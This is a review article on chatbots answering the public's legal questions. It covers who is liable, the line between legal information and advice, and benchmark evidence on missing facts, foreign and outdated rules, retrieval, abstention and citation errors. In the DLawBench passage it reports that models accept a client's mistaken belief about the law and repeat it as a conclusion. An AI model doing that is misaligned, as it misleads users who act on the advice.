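# Language models that answer the public's legal questions: how reliable they must be and who is liable when they are wrong

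## What public legal question answering is and who is involved

In public legal question answering, members of the public ask a computer system about the law and it replies in ordinary language, with no lawyer in between. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the system has usually been a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces its answer word by word. Most people use it as a chatbot, by exchanging messages with it. They ask about deposits, dismissals, refunds, parking fines and fire doors, and many intend to act on the reply.

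A driver in Germany might ask, "Who has priority at an unmarked intersection?" The answer is the vehicle coming from the right. This rule is in § 8 of the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), the German road traffic regulations, and learner drivers know it as *rechts vor links* (right before left). According to a textbook from the driving school 123fahrschule (2023), it applies where no priority sign, traffic light or police officer regulates the crossing.

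A wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a correct one. For *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, Siddig and Georges (2026) used language models to write correct answers and plausible false ones about the German StVO, producing 12,554 question-and-answer pairs. One false answer on § 8 was that the slower vehicle must always yield to faster traffic. No such rule exists, and a driver who believed it would expect a slow car from the right to wait. An answer can also be correct in one country but wrong in another. Austria has its own StVO, which also favours traffic from the right but gives rail vehicles priority even when they come from the left, according to JUSLINE's *§ 19 StVO 1960*. A chatbot that gave the German rule to a driver in Vienna would omit the priority for trams.

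### The systems and the people around them

The most familiar system is the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which was not designed specifically for legal work. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a person can receive an AI-written answer to a legal question without using a chatbot.

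A company's customer-service bot has a narrower purpose. An airline or a lettings agency puts it on a website to handle bookings or repairs, but "Can I have my money back?" is a question of contract and consumer law, even if the company doesn't see it that way. Public bodies also run assistants that answer questions about permits, taxes or benefits, and a citizen may reasonably assume the reply is the authority's own position. A legal-aid charity may offer a tool for one kind of problem, such as eviction, and can restrict the model to texts that its lawyers have checked.

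Some businesses sell legal help through AI. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), a study for the body that oversees the legal regulators of England and Wales, names three: CaseCraft.AI, which takes people through the small claims process; LawConnect, which gives instant advice on matters such as immigration and employment; and Garfield AI, which writes low-cost debt recovery letters. Garfield is also a law firm, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in 2025. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, a client of a regulated firm has professional oversight and an established complaints process, while a person who uses an AI tool directly may have neither. Regulated status may matter more to the customer than the software, since both kinds of service could use the same language model.

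A wrong answer can involve up to four parties. Suppose a car insurer offers its customers a chat assistant, and the driver asks it the intersection question. The company that trained the language model is the developer. The insurer, which offers the model to the public as a service, is the deployer. (With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both.) The driver is the user. If the driver trusts a wrong answer and hits a cyclist, the cyclist is the third party, who never saw the answer or any warning about it and never accepted the terms of use.

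People who rely on a model's output may have got it from someone else. *A Survey of Lay People's Willingness to Generate Legal Advice* (Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) describes the British tax appeal Harber v Commissioners for HMRC, in which a taxpayer relied on court decisions invented by a language model and supplied by "a friend in a solicitor's office". Experts who spoke to Keating and Gosling thought that responsibility could lie with developers, law firms, platforms or users, and regarded the matter as unresolved.

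### Legal information and legal advice

Legal information is a general statement of what the law says. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and gives a view on what that person should do. "Who has priority at an unmarked intersection?" is a request for information, and the answer is the same for every driver in Germany. A driver is requesting advice if they write, "A van came from my left at an unmarked crossing and hit my door. I was driving a little too fast. The van's insurer is offering to pay half. Should I accept?" A useful reply has to apply § 8 to the collision, weigh the driver's speed against the van's failure to yield, and recommend whether to accept the offer.

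In *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026), Stacey Marz, administrative director of the Alaska Supreme Court, describes legal advice in much the same way, as applying the law to a client's circumstances and then "recommending a course of action". She adds that the United States has no uniform definition of the practice of law. Canada has a similar problem. *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line* (Mach, 2025) reports that most provinces and territories forbid non-lawyers to give legal advice but do not restrict legal information, and that their regulators say little about which acts count as advice. Mark Doble, who runs the legal technology company Alexi, calls the framework "horribly ambiguous" and suspects that regulators prefer it that way because a vague rule lets them decide case by case.

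A reply such as "Since the van came from your left, it had to yield to you" is hard to classify as information or advice, because it applies the law to the user's facts but recommends nothing. By Marz's description it falls just short of advice, though a stricter regulator might disagree. Within a minute, a chatbot can go from stating the general rule to applying it to the user's case to saying "reject the offer", and nothing on the screen marks where information became advice.

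OpenAI's usage policy does not settle the matter either. Since October 2025 it has barred people from using the company's tools for "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, but it does not define legal advice. Colin Lachance, a lawyer who founded the legal learning platform LawQi, tried ChatGPT a few days later and got answers that, Mach writes, could be read as legal advice. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a release from the British legal charity JUSTICE, includes real queries from people seeking such advice. One reads "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit", followed by "What do i do?" Another person wanted help with "a legal reasoning on a disputed parking fine", according to the Law Gazette.

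The distinction matters for accuracy as well as licensing. Anyone can check a general statement against the statute, but advice can be wrong even when every statement of law in it is correct, because the user left out a fact that mattered. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may well point her to the relevant paragraph. A lawyer would also want to know what she told the supplier when she heard about the delay, which she may never have thought to mention.

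### Some legal terms

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm another person. Drivers owe this duty to other road users, and solicitors owe it to their clients. It is much less clear whether the developer or deployer of a chatbot owes it to a stranger who types in a question.

To prove negligence, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being careless, and caused them damage as a result. A defendant who took reasonable care but made an honest mistake was not negligent.

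Product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. In those cases, the dispute is about the state of the product rather than the producer's conduct. Claims about chatbots also raise the prior question of whether a language model, or the text it produces, is a product at all.

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. For example, a driver suffers this kind of loss by settling for half the repair bill on a chatbot's advice when they could have recovered all of it. Courts in many countries compensate such losses far less readily than physical injury. This puts users at a disadvantage, because a bad answer about a tenancy or a tax return usually costs them only money.

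Governments reserve certain legal work for people who hold a licence. In US states and Canadian provinces, this generally includes giving legal advice, and doing reserved work without a licence is called the unauthorised practice of law. In Nippon Life v. OpenAI, an insurer argues before a US court that ChatGPT has done this. England and Wales reserve only a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, and let anyone give most legal advice.

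### Why people ask, and how many do

Lawyers are expensive and, for many problems, hard to find. The Legal Services Board, the oversight regulator that commissioned Keating and Gosling's study, surveyed 17,688 people in England and Wales in 2023 and found that 32% of those with a legal need had an unmet one. The main reason was failure to get professional help, which affected 20% of everyone with a legal need, most often because they could not find anyone able or willing to take the problem on. Unmet need was highest in family matters, at 40%, and lowest for injuries, at 27%. The Legal Services Board (2026) gives 32% as the share of people with a legal problem who receive no professional support, but the survey's nearest figure for that is 20%.

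The shortage is worse for poor Americans. Legal-aid organisations turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed*, and a single person with an income above $19,950 is not eligible. In the survey behind the corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), 46% of low-income people who had not sought legal help for a problem gave cost as a reason.

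Price is only one of the reasons people take legal questions to AI. In a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, described in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026), 39% said they would consider using AI instead of a solicitor for a legal question. Their reasons for preferring AI to a professional were speed (43%), availability at any hour (42%) and price (41%). About a fifth did not want to feel embarrassed or judged.

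People's willingness to ask a language model for legal advice also depends on the field of law. Seabrooke and colleagues found that 45% of their participants were somewhat or extremely likely to do so in future. The figure was 58% for tenancy, 55% for planning, 53% for tax and 52% for traffic, but 39% for divorce and only 25% for suing or being sued. The paper suggests that participants may have thought a divorce or a lawsuit unlikely to happen to them, so the lower figures do not necessarily show caution where the stakes are high. The sample was small, as the researchers recruited 150 people online and lost the data of 45 to a technical fault. Only 17 participants had already asked a language model for legal advice.

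JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a newer and much larger survey, which measured actual use. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but it came from an online panel, whose members are probably more at ease with chatbots than the general public.

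Davies cites a 2026 survey by Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, a higher share than in the British study. Clio sells software to law firms and has an interest in the subject. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Clio counted any legal question from any adult, while the British study counted only people with a recent dispute.

A common argument against restricting such tools is that most people would otherwise have no help at all. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, says in Butler that Utah's test for new legal services is whether they are better than the "absolute nothing" people have now. The British survey data only partly support this argument. Just 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.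 But they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). JUSTICE concludes that chatbots supplement other help more than they replace it. That seems right for the people in the sample, but the survey does not show whether some of them skipped the solicitor because they had a chatbot or turned to the chatbot because they could not get a solicitor.

People already use AI tools for legal questions, but in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US citizens, 45% opposed letting public AI tools give personalised legal advice and 27% were in favour. The people Keating and Gosling consulted were more favourable, provided there was a minimum guarantee of accuracy and a route to redress for harm. They did not think free services should be exempt. Whether a provider could meet those conditions depends on how accurate the answers are, how accurate they would have to be before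 the public may use them, and who is liable, to the user or to the cyclist, when an answer is wrong. Lawyers and other professionals have long worked under rules about who may advise the public and who pays for mistakes, and a further question is which of those rules can serve as precedents.

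## How a question about a traffic or fire rule gets a wrong answer

Suppose the driver from the unmarked crossing describes the collision to an insurer's chat assistant. For the reply to be right, the message has to contain the facts that decide the case, and the assistant has to apply the law of the right country as it stood on the day of the accident. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they search a collection of legal texts and give the closest passages to the language model before it answers. If so, the search has to return the right passages. The model then has to account for any exception and refrain from answering if something it needs is missing. Later steps usually don't correct a mistake made in an earlier one.

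### Facts the user leaves out

Under section 8 of the StVO, the right-before-left rule does not apply to vehicles joining the road from a field or forest track. A driver who came off such a track and collided with a van coming from the left therefore had to yield, but may not think to mention the track when asking about the collision.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much people leave out. They recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, and chose 50 Chinese court judgments that each depended on two disputed points. Two legal experts marked the facts that mattered most to those points. The students read the plaintiff's claims and the facts of a case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether the claims would succeed. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the marked facts, while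 law students included 86.6% in only slightly longer messages. Of the lay students' 400 messages, 176 lacked at least one decisive fact, compared with 83 of the law students' 400.

People remember their own disputes better than these students remembered a stranger's lawsuit, but they may leave out embarrassing facts, such as how fast they were driving. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

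The researchers then sent messages that lacked a decisive fact to three language models and had a fourth model sort the replies.

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user that information was missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave general advice that allowed for the missing fact | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
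| Predicted the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

General advice can be good if it explains how the outcome depends on the missing fact. But between 59.5% and 68.3% of the replies ignored the missing fact or predicted a verdict despite it. One message came from the case of a farmer who had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated, and the two signed a document. Days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks, and he wanted 4,500 yuan for them. The message left out the document's terms, which might have given her the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss."

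Newer models still have trouble noticing that facts are missing and asking for them, even when instructed to ask. For their main test, Zhang and colleagues turned 432 judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Claude Opus 5 was the best of ten models at telling them apart, with a score of 0.72 out of 1 (macro-F1, which averages performance on the two types). When the researchers required it to ask something, it failed to produce any relevant, answerable question within two rounds in 25.8% of cases.

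The study also compared the models' predictions with the real verdicts, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 on the incomplete consultations, 0.518 after it had asked questions, and 0.646 on the complete ones. In a separate comparison, questions that missed the decisive fact lowered its score to 0.386, below its score with no questions. A chatbot that asks many questions may therefore look careful but predict less accurately. The consultations were artificial, though, and a language model played the client.

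Users also sometimes state mistaken beliefs about the law. According to *DLawBench* (2026), a test of multi-turn legal consultations, models may accept a client's misunderstanding as a premise and repeat it as a professional conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on the benchmark's Resolution measure, which the paper links to weak reconstruction of the facts. A driver who writes "I was the slower car, so I had to yield. How much do I owe?" may be given an amount without being told that their understanding of the rule is wrong. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring replies to members of the public and found that models often failed to connect events with their legal consequences or to ask for proof of key facts.

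### The wrong country's rule

The driver may not name the country, and the language of the question may not identify it, since people write German in Germany, Austria and much of Switzerland. Naming the country helps, but models answer more accurately for some countries than for others. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries and named the country in each. On questions about a single rule, six commercial models averaged 86.3% for the United States, 85.9% for China, 83.6% for the United Kingdom, 79.1% for Australia and 73.9% for Japan. The models may have seen less text about Japanese and Australian rules. Driving on the left cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the British also drive on the left.

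Siddig and Georges, whose questions about the StVO produced the false rule about slower vehicles, studied whether training on one country's traffic law helps with another's. They tested small classifiers, which label a proposed answer to a question as correct or incorrect but cannot write replies. After training on the StVO, the best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.864 on questions about ten sections of the regulations they had kept out of the training data.

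The researchers then tried the classifiers on 963 Austrian and 625 Irish driving-theory questions, without any training on those countries' rules. StVO training raised scores by 0.041 to 0.158 on the Austrian questions. On the Irish ones it raised them by 0.002 to 0.082, except for one classifier that got worse. Siddig and Georges attribute the larger Austrian gains to the greater overlap between Austrian and German rules. But a model that treats Austrian law as German law will be right most of the time and wrong about the tram from the left, and readers can't tell from an average score whether a model makes this mistake.

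An automatic filter checked the German questions for such things as length, traffic vocabulary and overlap with the source, but no legal expert validated even a sample. The Austrian and Irish collections date from 2013 and 2016, so some of their answers may be out of date. Siddig and Georges strongly discourage use in safety-critical settings, such as automated driver assessment, without human oversight.

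### The passage that resembles the question

Even when a search covers the right country's law, it can return a relevant passage that does not contain the answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this problem, SearchFireSafety, built from South Korean fire law. That law runs from an act through an enforcement decree and an enforcement rule to a technical standard. The act states general duties, while the measurements are mostly in the lower layers. A question in ordinary words tends to resemble a passage near the top, but the figure that answers it may be two references away or in a different statute.

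One real question was about a second floor of 1,015 square metres, with an open-air corridor along one side and no windows in the inner walls. The person wanted to know whether this was a "windowless floor", a category that requires extensive equipment, such as sprinklers. The answer depended on whether the floor area extended to the outer edge of the corridor or only to the surface of the inner walls.

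Article 2 of the fire decree defines a windowless floor as one above ground whose openings total no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area, counting only openings that a circle 50 centimetres across can fit through. A search finds this article easily because it shares so many words with the question. But Article 2 leaves the measurement of floor area to Article 119 of the decree under the Building Act, which uses the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. The National Fire Agency answered that floor area is measured to the centrelines, not the inner wall surface, even though the corridor was open to the outside.

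The definition of floor area can change the result. With a floor area of 1,015 square metres, the threshold is 33.8 square metres of openings. If the owner measured to the inner walls and got, say, 900 square metres, the threshold would drop to 30. A floor with 32 square metres of openings would then seem to pass, although it is legally windowless. The owner might therefore leave out sprinklers that the law requires.

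The collection contains 131 statutes and regulations in 4,467 passages, as they stood on 30 April 2025. Chae and colleagues took 876 real questions from a government petition portal, together with the fire agency's official answers. Nearly half of these questions (46.6%) were about installation methods and technical standards, the details that the act leaves to the lower layers. GPT-4o wrote another 5,091 multiple-choice questions from pairs of passages in which one refers to the other. The researchers kept 3,395 of them; those they discarded included 1,076 that a reader could answer from the first passage alone.

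They tested the search by itself on the real questions. Their main measure was recall, the share of the needed passages that the search returns. In the first ten results, a traditional keyword search had a recall of 23.4%. Two systems that compare meanings, Qwen3-Emb-0.6B and BGE-M3, reached 48.7% and 53.8%.

The researchers then made the search follow citations. Each of the top 15 passages gives a bonus to the passages it cites. The bonus is smaller if it cites many passages, or if many other passages cite the same target. If *S* is a passage's similarity to the question and *B* is its bonus, its new score is

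*S* + 0.3 × *B* × (1 − *S*)

Because of the last factor, passages least similar to the question gain the most. With a bonus of 0.5, a passage scoring 0.30 rises to 0.405, while one scoring 0.80 rises only to 0.83. Article 119 could move up the list this way because Article 2 cites it.

When the search followed citations, recall in the first ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% for Qwen3-Emb-0.6B, and from 53.8% to 54.7% for BGE-M3. Chae and colleagues call the improvement substantial, which overstates BGE-M3's gain of 0.9 percentage points. Training BGE-M3 on fire-law questions as well raised its recall to 58.4%, which still left about four in ten needed passages out of the first ten results.

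These gaps affect the answers. An automatic grader accepted 24.5% of GPT-4o's replies to the real questions when the model had no documents, 44.0% when it had the top five search results, and 59.0% when it had exactly the right passages. The grader was too strict. A human check found that it wrongly rejected 10.8% of the replies and wrongly accepted 0.9%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current chatbot would probably do better, partly because it can search several times and look up Article 119 itself.

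### A rule that has changed

South Korea split its National Fire Safety Code into a performance code and a technical code in 2022. Chae and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o often gave obsolete standards. They also found that commercial search engines often still ranked pages about the old code highest, because those pages had collected years of clicks. Recent amendments are hard for language models for a similar reason. Handbooks, forums and news sites have repeated the old rule for years, while few sources state the new one.

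Only a small share of law may change in any one year. *NitiBench+* (2026) rechecked an earlier benchmark of Thai legal questions, built on the statutes of 2024, and found that 2.3% of its citations were out of date two years later. One was the section on the age of marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act had amended. But people probably ask more often about rules that have just been in the news, so the share of outdated answers could be higher than 2.3%. More than half of the acts the study counted (55%) amended or repealed existing statutes.

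An answer can also be wrong because it applies a rule that is too new. If the driver's accident happened in December and the rule changed in January, the December version normally governs the claim, even if the driver asks in March. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests for both errors with 312 expert-validated questions about German statutes. It compares five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek working alone, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that first identify the date of the facts and then remove every version of the law that was not in force on that date. The paper concludes that reliable answers require the date to be a hard constraint. The system has to exclude the wrong versions, because a search that merely prefers the right version can still return a wrong one.

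*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to change answers that had been correct. Stating clearly when the old text stopped applying helped the larger models.

The date printed on a legal text does not always show whether the text applies. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes cases where a later law replaces an earlier one without mentioning it, often by setting a new threshold, and cases where an official correction changes a figure. A legislature can also publish a rule months before it takes effect. *LexKairos* (2026) therefore tests whether models can identify when a given version took effect and which version was in force on a given day.

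### Exceptions and conflicting rules

If a police officer waves a driver through a red light, a model that considers only the rule about red lights will give the wrong answer. To measure this kind of error, Ma and colleagues sorted their questions into five levels. Questions at the lowest level involve one rule, those at the next three combine compatible rules, and those at the highest involve conflicting rules.

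In the text-only version, GPT-5 pro correctly answered 89.2% of the single-rule questions, between 75.8% and 87.0% of those with compatible rules, and 47.4% of those with conflicting rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on conflicting rules, with 46.8% and 46.6%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from the version with images.

The fall is large, but the conflict questions are open to criticism. Ma and colleagues based the correct answers for all five countries on a single order of priority from Chinese road traffic law, which puts pedestrian safety first and an officer's commands above traffic lights. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the questions, and accepted only those that it, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged valid. People checked 5% of the accepted questions. The three models then failed more than half of the conflict questions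 whose answers they had approved. They could apparently recognise a correct answer when given the rules, but often did not pick it when given only the scenario.

### An answer where none was possible

Sometimes the system should abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating what it would need to know. Chae and colleagues tested this with their constructed questions. For instance, they gave a model the passage with the one-thirtieth rule but withheld the passage that defines floor area. One of the answer options was that the given information was not enough, and they instructed the model to choose it if the text did not contain the answer.

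GPT-4o abstained in 72.1% of these cases. Four models from other developers did worse, with abstention rates from 54.4% for Qwen3-32B down to 43.0% for HyperClovaX-14B, which gave an unsupported answer to more than half of the questions. With both passages, all five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly, so a test that always supplied the right documents would not have revealed the problem.

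Some of the unsupported answers were probably legally correct. A model can reproduce the definition of floor area from its training, and GPT-4o answered 66.6% of the questions correctly with no documents. The test still counted answers drawn from training as failures, so these failure rates do not measure how often the models got the law wrong. However, the instructions made abstention easier than it is in ordinary use, where few people tell a chatbot to decline if it is unsure.

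A cautious model may also decline questions that it could have answered. When GPT-4o had both passages, it got only 1.3% of the questions wrong but declined 13.4% that it could have answered. Qwen3-32B got 9.5% wrong and declined 4.5%.

Training a model on legal texts can make it less cautious. Chae and colleagues further trained two Qwen3 models on a legal collection. Both became more accurate when they had all the passages or none, but abstained less often when one was missing. A chatbot advertised as trained on the law may therefore be more knowledgeable but less cautious. This does not happen with every legal model. In consultation tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese legal model LegalOne-8B was better than five general open models at detecting that a user's account was incomplete, while LawLLM-7B, another legal model, came last of the ten models tested.

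### Numbers, and the shortage of driving tests

If a model writes 50 km/h where the legal limit is 30, the rest of the sentence is still correct, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the wording. Local limits are even harder for a model to get right, because its training data may contain the same sentence many times with a different number for each place.

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) found this weakness in a test based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC, described in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step with retrieved handbook passages, it answered 92.0% of the text questions correctly. It scored 97.3% on right of way and lane selection, but only 76.7% on speed and distance limits. Wei and colleagues attribute such errors to weak numerical reasoning. Another possible cause is that the search covered every state's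 handbook at once and could return the wrong state's limit.

The overall score may overstate GPT-4o's accuracy because GPT-4o also wrote the questions, although people checked them. On a harder set of 1,249 text questions, it scored 78.9%. When shown pictures of intersections, it correctly identified who had right of way in only 50.5% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the layout and camera angle. A driver who uploads a photo of an intersection therefore can't expect the accuracy GPT-4o showed on text questions.

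Few studies have tested chatbots on driving rules. An earlier one, *TransportationGames* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), included questions about numbers and years in Chinese traffic regulations. *AgentDrive* (2026) describes another, by Tang and colleagues, in which only GPT-4 consistently passed driving-theory questions. The most useful recent tests, by Wei and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, include no models released in 2026, so current models would probably score higher. Both tests are also multiple-choice, whereas a person with a parking fine has no list of answers to choose from.

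### What an official, dated text repairs

Retrieving the official text works best against errors of recall. In the fire-law test by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 18.5% of the constructed questions wrong without documents and 1.3% wrong when given both passages it needed. The model can take the number from the text instead of recalling it, and the user can check it against the source. If the collection contains only one country's law and records when each version was in force, the system can also exclude foreign and outdated rules before they reach the model.

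Retrieval helps less with questions that require several rules at once. When Ma and colleagues gave five small open models passages from the official rule books, average accuracy rose only 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points above step-by-step reasoning. On questions with conflicting rules, the best model reached 40.9% accuracy. The official text also can't supply a fact that the user left out. For example, the StVO contains the exception for field tracks, but only the driver knows whether the car came from one.

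About 2% of the Korean provisions contained tables or formulas that the official website displayed as images, and many annexes were PDF files, so an ordinary text search would have missed some of the measurements that people ask about most. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe this material and then corrected the transcription by hand. Their collection stops at 30 April 2025, and they rule out its use for compliance decisions, engineering or safety inspections. A public service would have to repeat the work whenever the law changed.

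## How accurate the answers are in tests

Tests measure accuracy in different ways. For the unmarked intersection, a multiple-choice test checks whether the model picks "the vehicle from the right". In a free-text test, the model writes out the rule and a grader compares the answer with an expert's. A citation test checks whether the provision the model cites exists and supports the claim, as § 8 of the StVO does here. Checking whether the driver could safely act on the advice takes more work, because someone who knows the law has to read the whole reply and consider what it left out.

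A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, even within a single field of law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik got satisfactory scores on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, which requires a judgment on a case. The models cited provisions incorrectly and argued weakly, although they could search a collection of Polish procurement law.

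Experts sometimes disagree about what a correct answer is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same essays under the same official rules. Some answers to a question about company directors reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that decided it. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The omission might not matter to a layperson who only wants to know the outcome, but anyone who has to defend the answer to an opponent needs the missing section. Of 26 language models that also graded the essays, 22 scored these answers in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one.

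### Two early studies of American law

Much of the public discussion still relies on two studies of US law. One, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), examined the errors of general chatbots. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), models such as GPT-4 gave fabricated or incorrect content on more than half of legal queries and were poor at recognising their own mistakes.

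Magesh and colleagues then tested research tools that companies sell to lawyers: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. These tools use retrieval, and their marketing had included the phrase "hallucination-free". They were wrong between 17% and 33% of the time. The results showed that searching a professional legal database reduces errors but does not eliminate them. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so neither study measures how often a chatbot is wrong today.

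### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The test by Manrique and colleagues is newer and unusually detailed. Law students and a legal team at the Universidad de los Andes wrote questions in ten areas of law, from family to tax. Three legal specialists reviewed them, and the team edited 93% of the questions it kept. The final test has 1,042 questions. Of these, 305 are multiple-choice, 682 require a short, specific answer (such as the date a trade agreement took effect), and 55 require a full analysis of a case described in the question.

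Fifteen models answered without web access, so the test measured what they had retained from training. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 0.25, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.905, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (0.869), GPT-5.4 (0.859) and GLM 5.2 (0.856). Command R scored lowest at 0.577. The models did best on labour, tax and civil law, averaging about 0.80, and worst on procedural and administrative law, at 0.71. The public may need procedural law as much as any other kind, since it covers deadlines and which authority to go to.

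When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If two chatbots give the same deadline, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the date is right than it seems. A user who gets two different dates knows to check, because at least one must be wrong.

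Scores on the 737 free-text questions were much lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored highest with 0.451, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.447. The study also examined the legal provisions that the models cited in answers to 350 of these questions. The table shows the strongest and the weakest model on citations, with the figures for all 15.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text | Cited provisions that were correct |
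|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.451 | 90.3% |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.695 | 0.330 | 23.1% |
| All 15 models | 0.746 | 0.373 | 53.2% |

Of 5,140 citations, 45.2% named a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% named one that does not exist. Invented citations have embarrassed lawyers in court, but wrong citations to real law are harder for a layperson to detect, because a tenant who looks up the article and finds that it exists may not check whether it supports the claim.

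GPT-5.4 classified the citations, including its own. As a check, a legal expert and two students looked up the provisions cited in a sample of answers. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer contained a bad citation for 91% of these answers, and they confirmed every bad citation it had reported. Its mistakes in the sample were therefore all bad citations it had missed, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat below 53.2%.

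The average of about half also includes several weak or old models that few members of the public use. GPT-5.4's figure of 90.3% is a better guide to how accurate a leading chatbot is, but about one wrong provision in ten is still a lot for someone who plans to quote the answer to a landlord.

### Why 0.45 does not mean 55% wrong

It may seem odd that GPT-5.4 cited the right provision nine times out of ten but scored only 0.451 on free text. The scoring method explains much of the gap. A grader model breaks the answer and the expert's reference answer into separate statements. It then counts the statements that match (*M*), the extra ones that appear only in the model's answer (*E*), and the missing ones that appear only in the reference (*X*). These counts give a measure called F1:

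F1 = *M* / (*M* + ½(*E* + *X*))

The final score also includes *S*, a measure of how similar the two texts are in meaning:

Score = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × *S*

Two grader models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, scored each answer, and the researchers averaged the results.

An extra statement lowers the score even if it is true. Suppose the question is which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, and the reference contains only the correct fact, Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022. If *S* is 0.8 each time, three possible answers would score as follows.

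| Answer | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right article and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The right article and three other true statements | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The wrong article and nothing else | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The researchers had instructed the models to write three to five sentences on questions like this, so a model would naturally give the second kind of answer. That answer would help the person who asked, yet it scores only 0.50, while a completely wrong answer still gets 0.20. An average of 0.45 could therefore come from many mixtures of right, wrong and long-winded answers. Manrique and colleagues suggest that even a model that reaches 0.86 on multiple choice could get most free-text questions wrong, but the average score isn't enough to support that. Still, extra sentences can't fully explain the low average, because longer answers tended to score higher by covering more of what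 the experts had written.

A second grading method gives a better idea of quality. GPT-5.4 rated a subset of the answers from 1 to 5, and the legal expert's team rated 323 of them without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings or which model had written each answer. The team's average rating was 2.85, compared with 2.32 from GPT-5.4. The team rated 41.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, compared with only 8.8% for GPT-5.4. This comparison can't be used to correct the 0.45 directly, because that is a different score. But the two automatic methods ranked the models in almost the same order, and both may be too harsh.

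Automatic graders can also err in the other direction. In the Polish exam, the grader model was more lenient than the official examiners. People therefore need to check any legal accuracy figure from an automatic grader, because no standard correction can fix errors that go in both directions.

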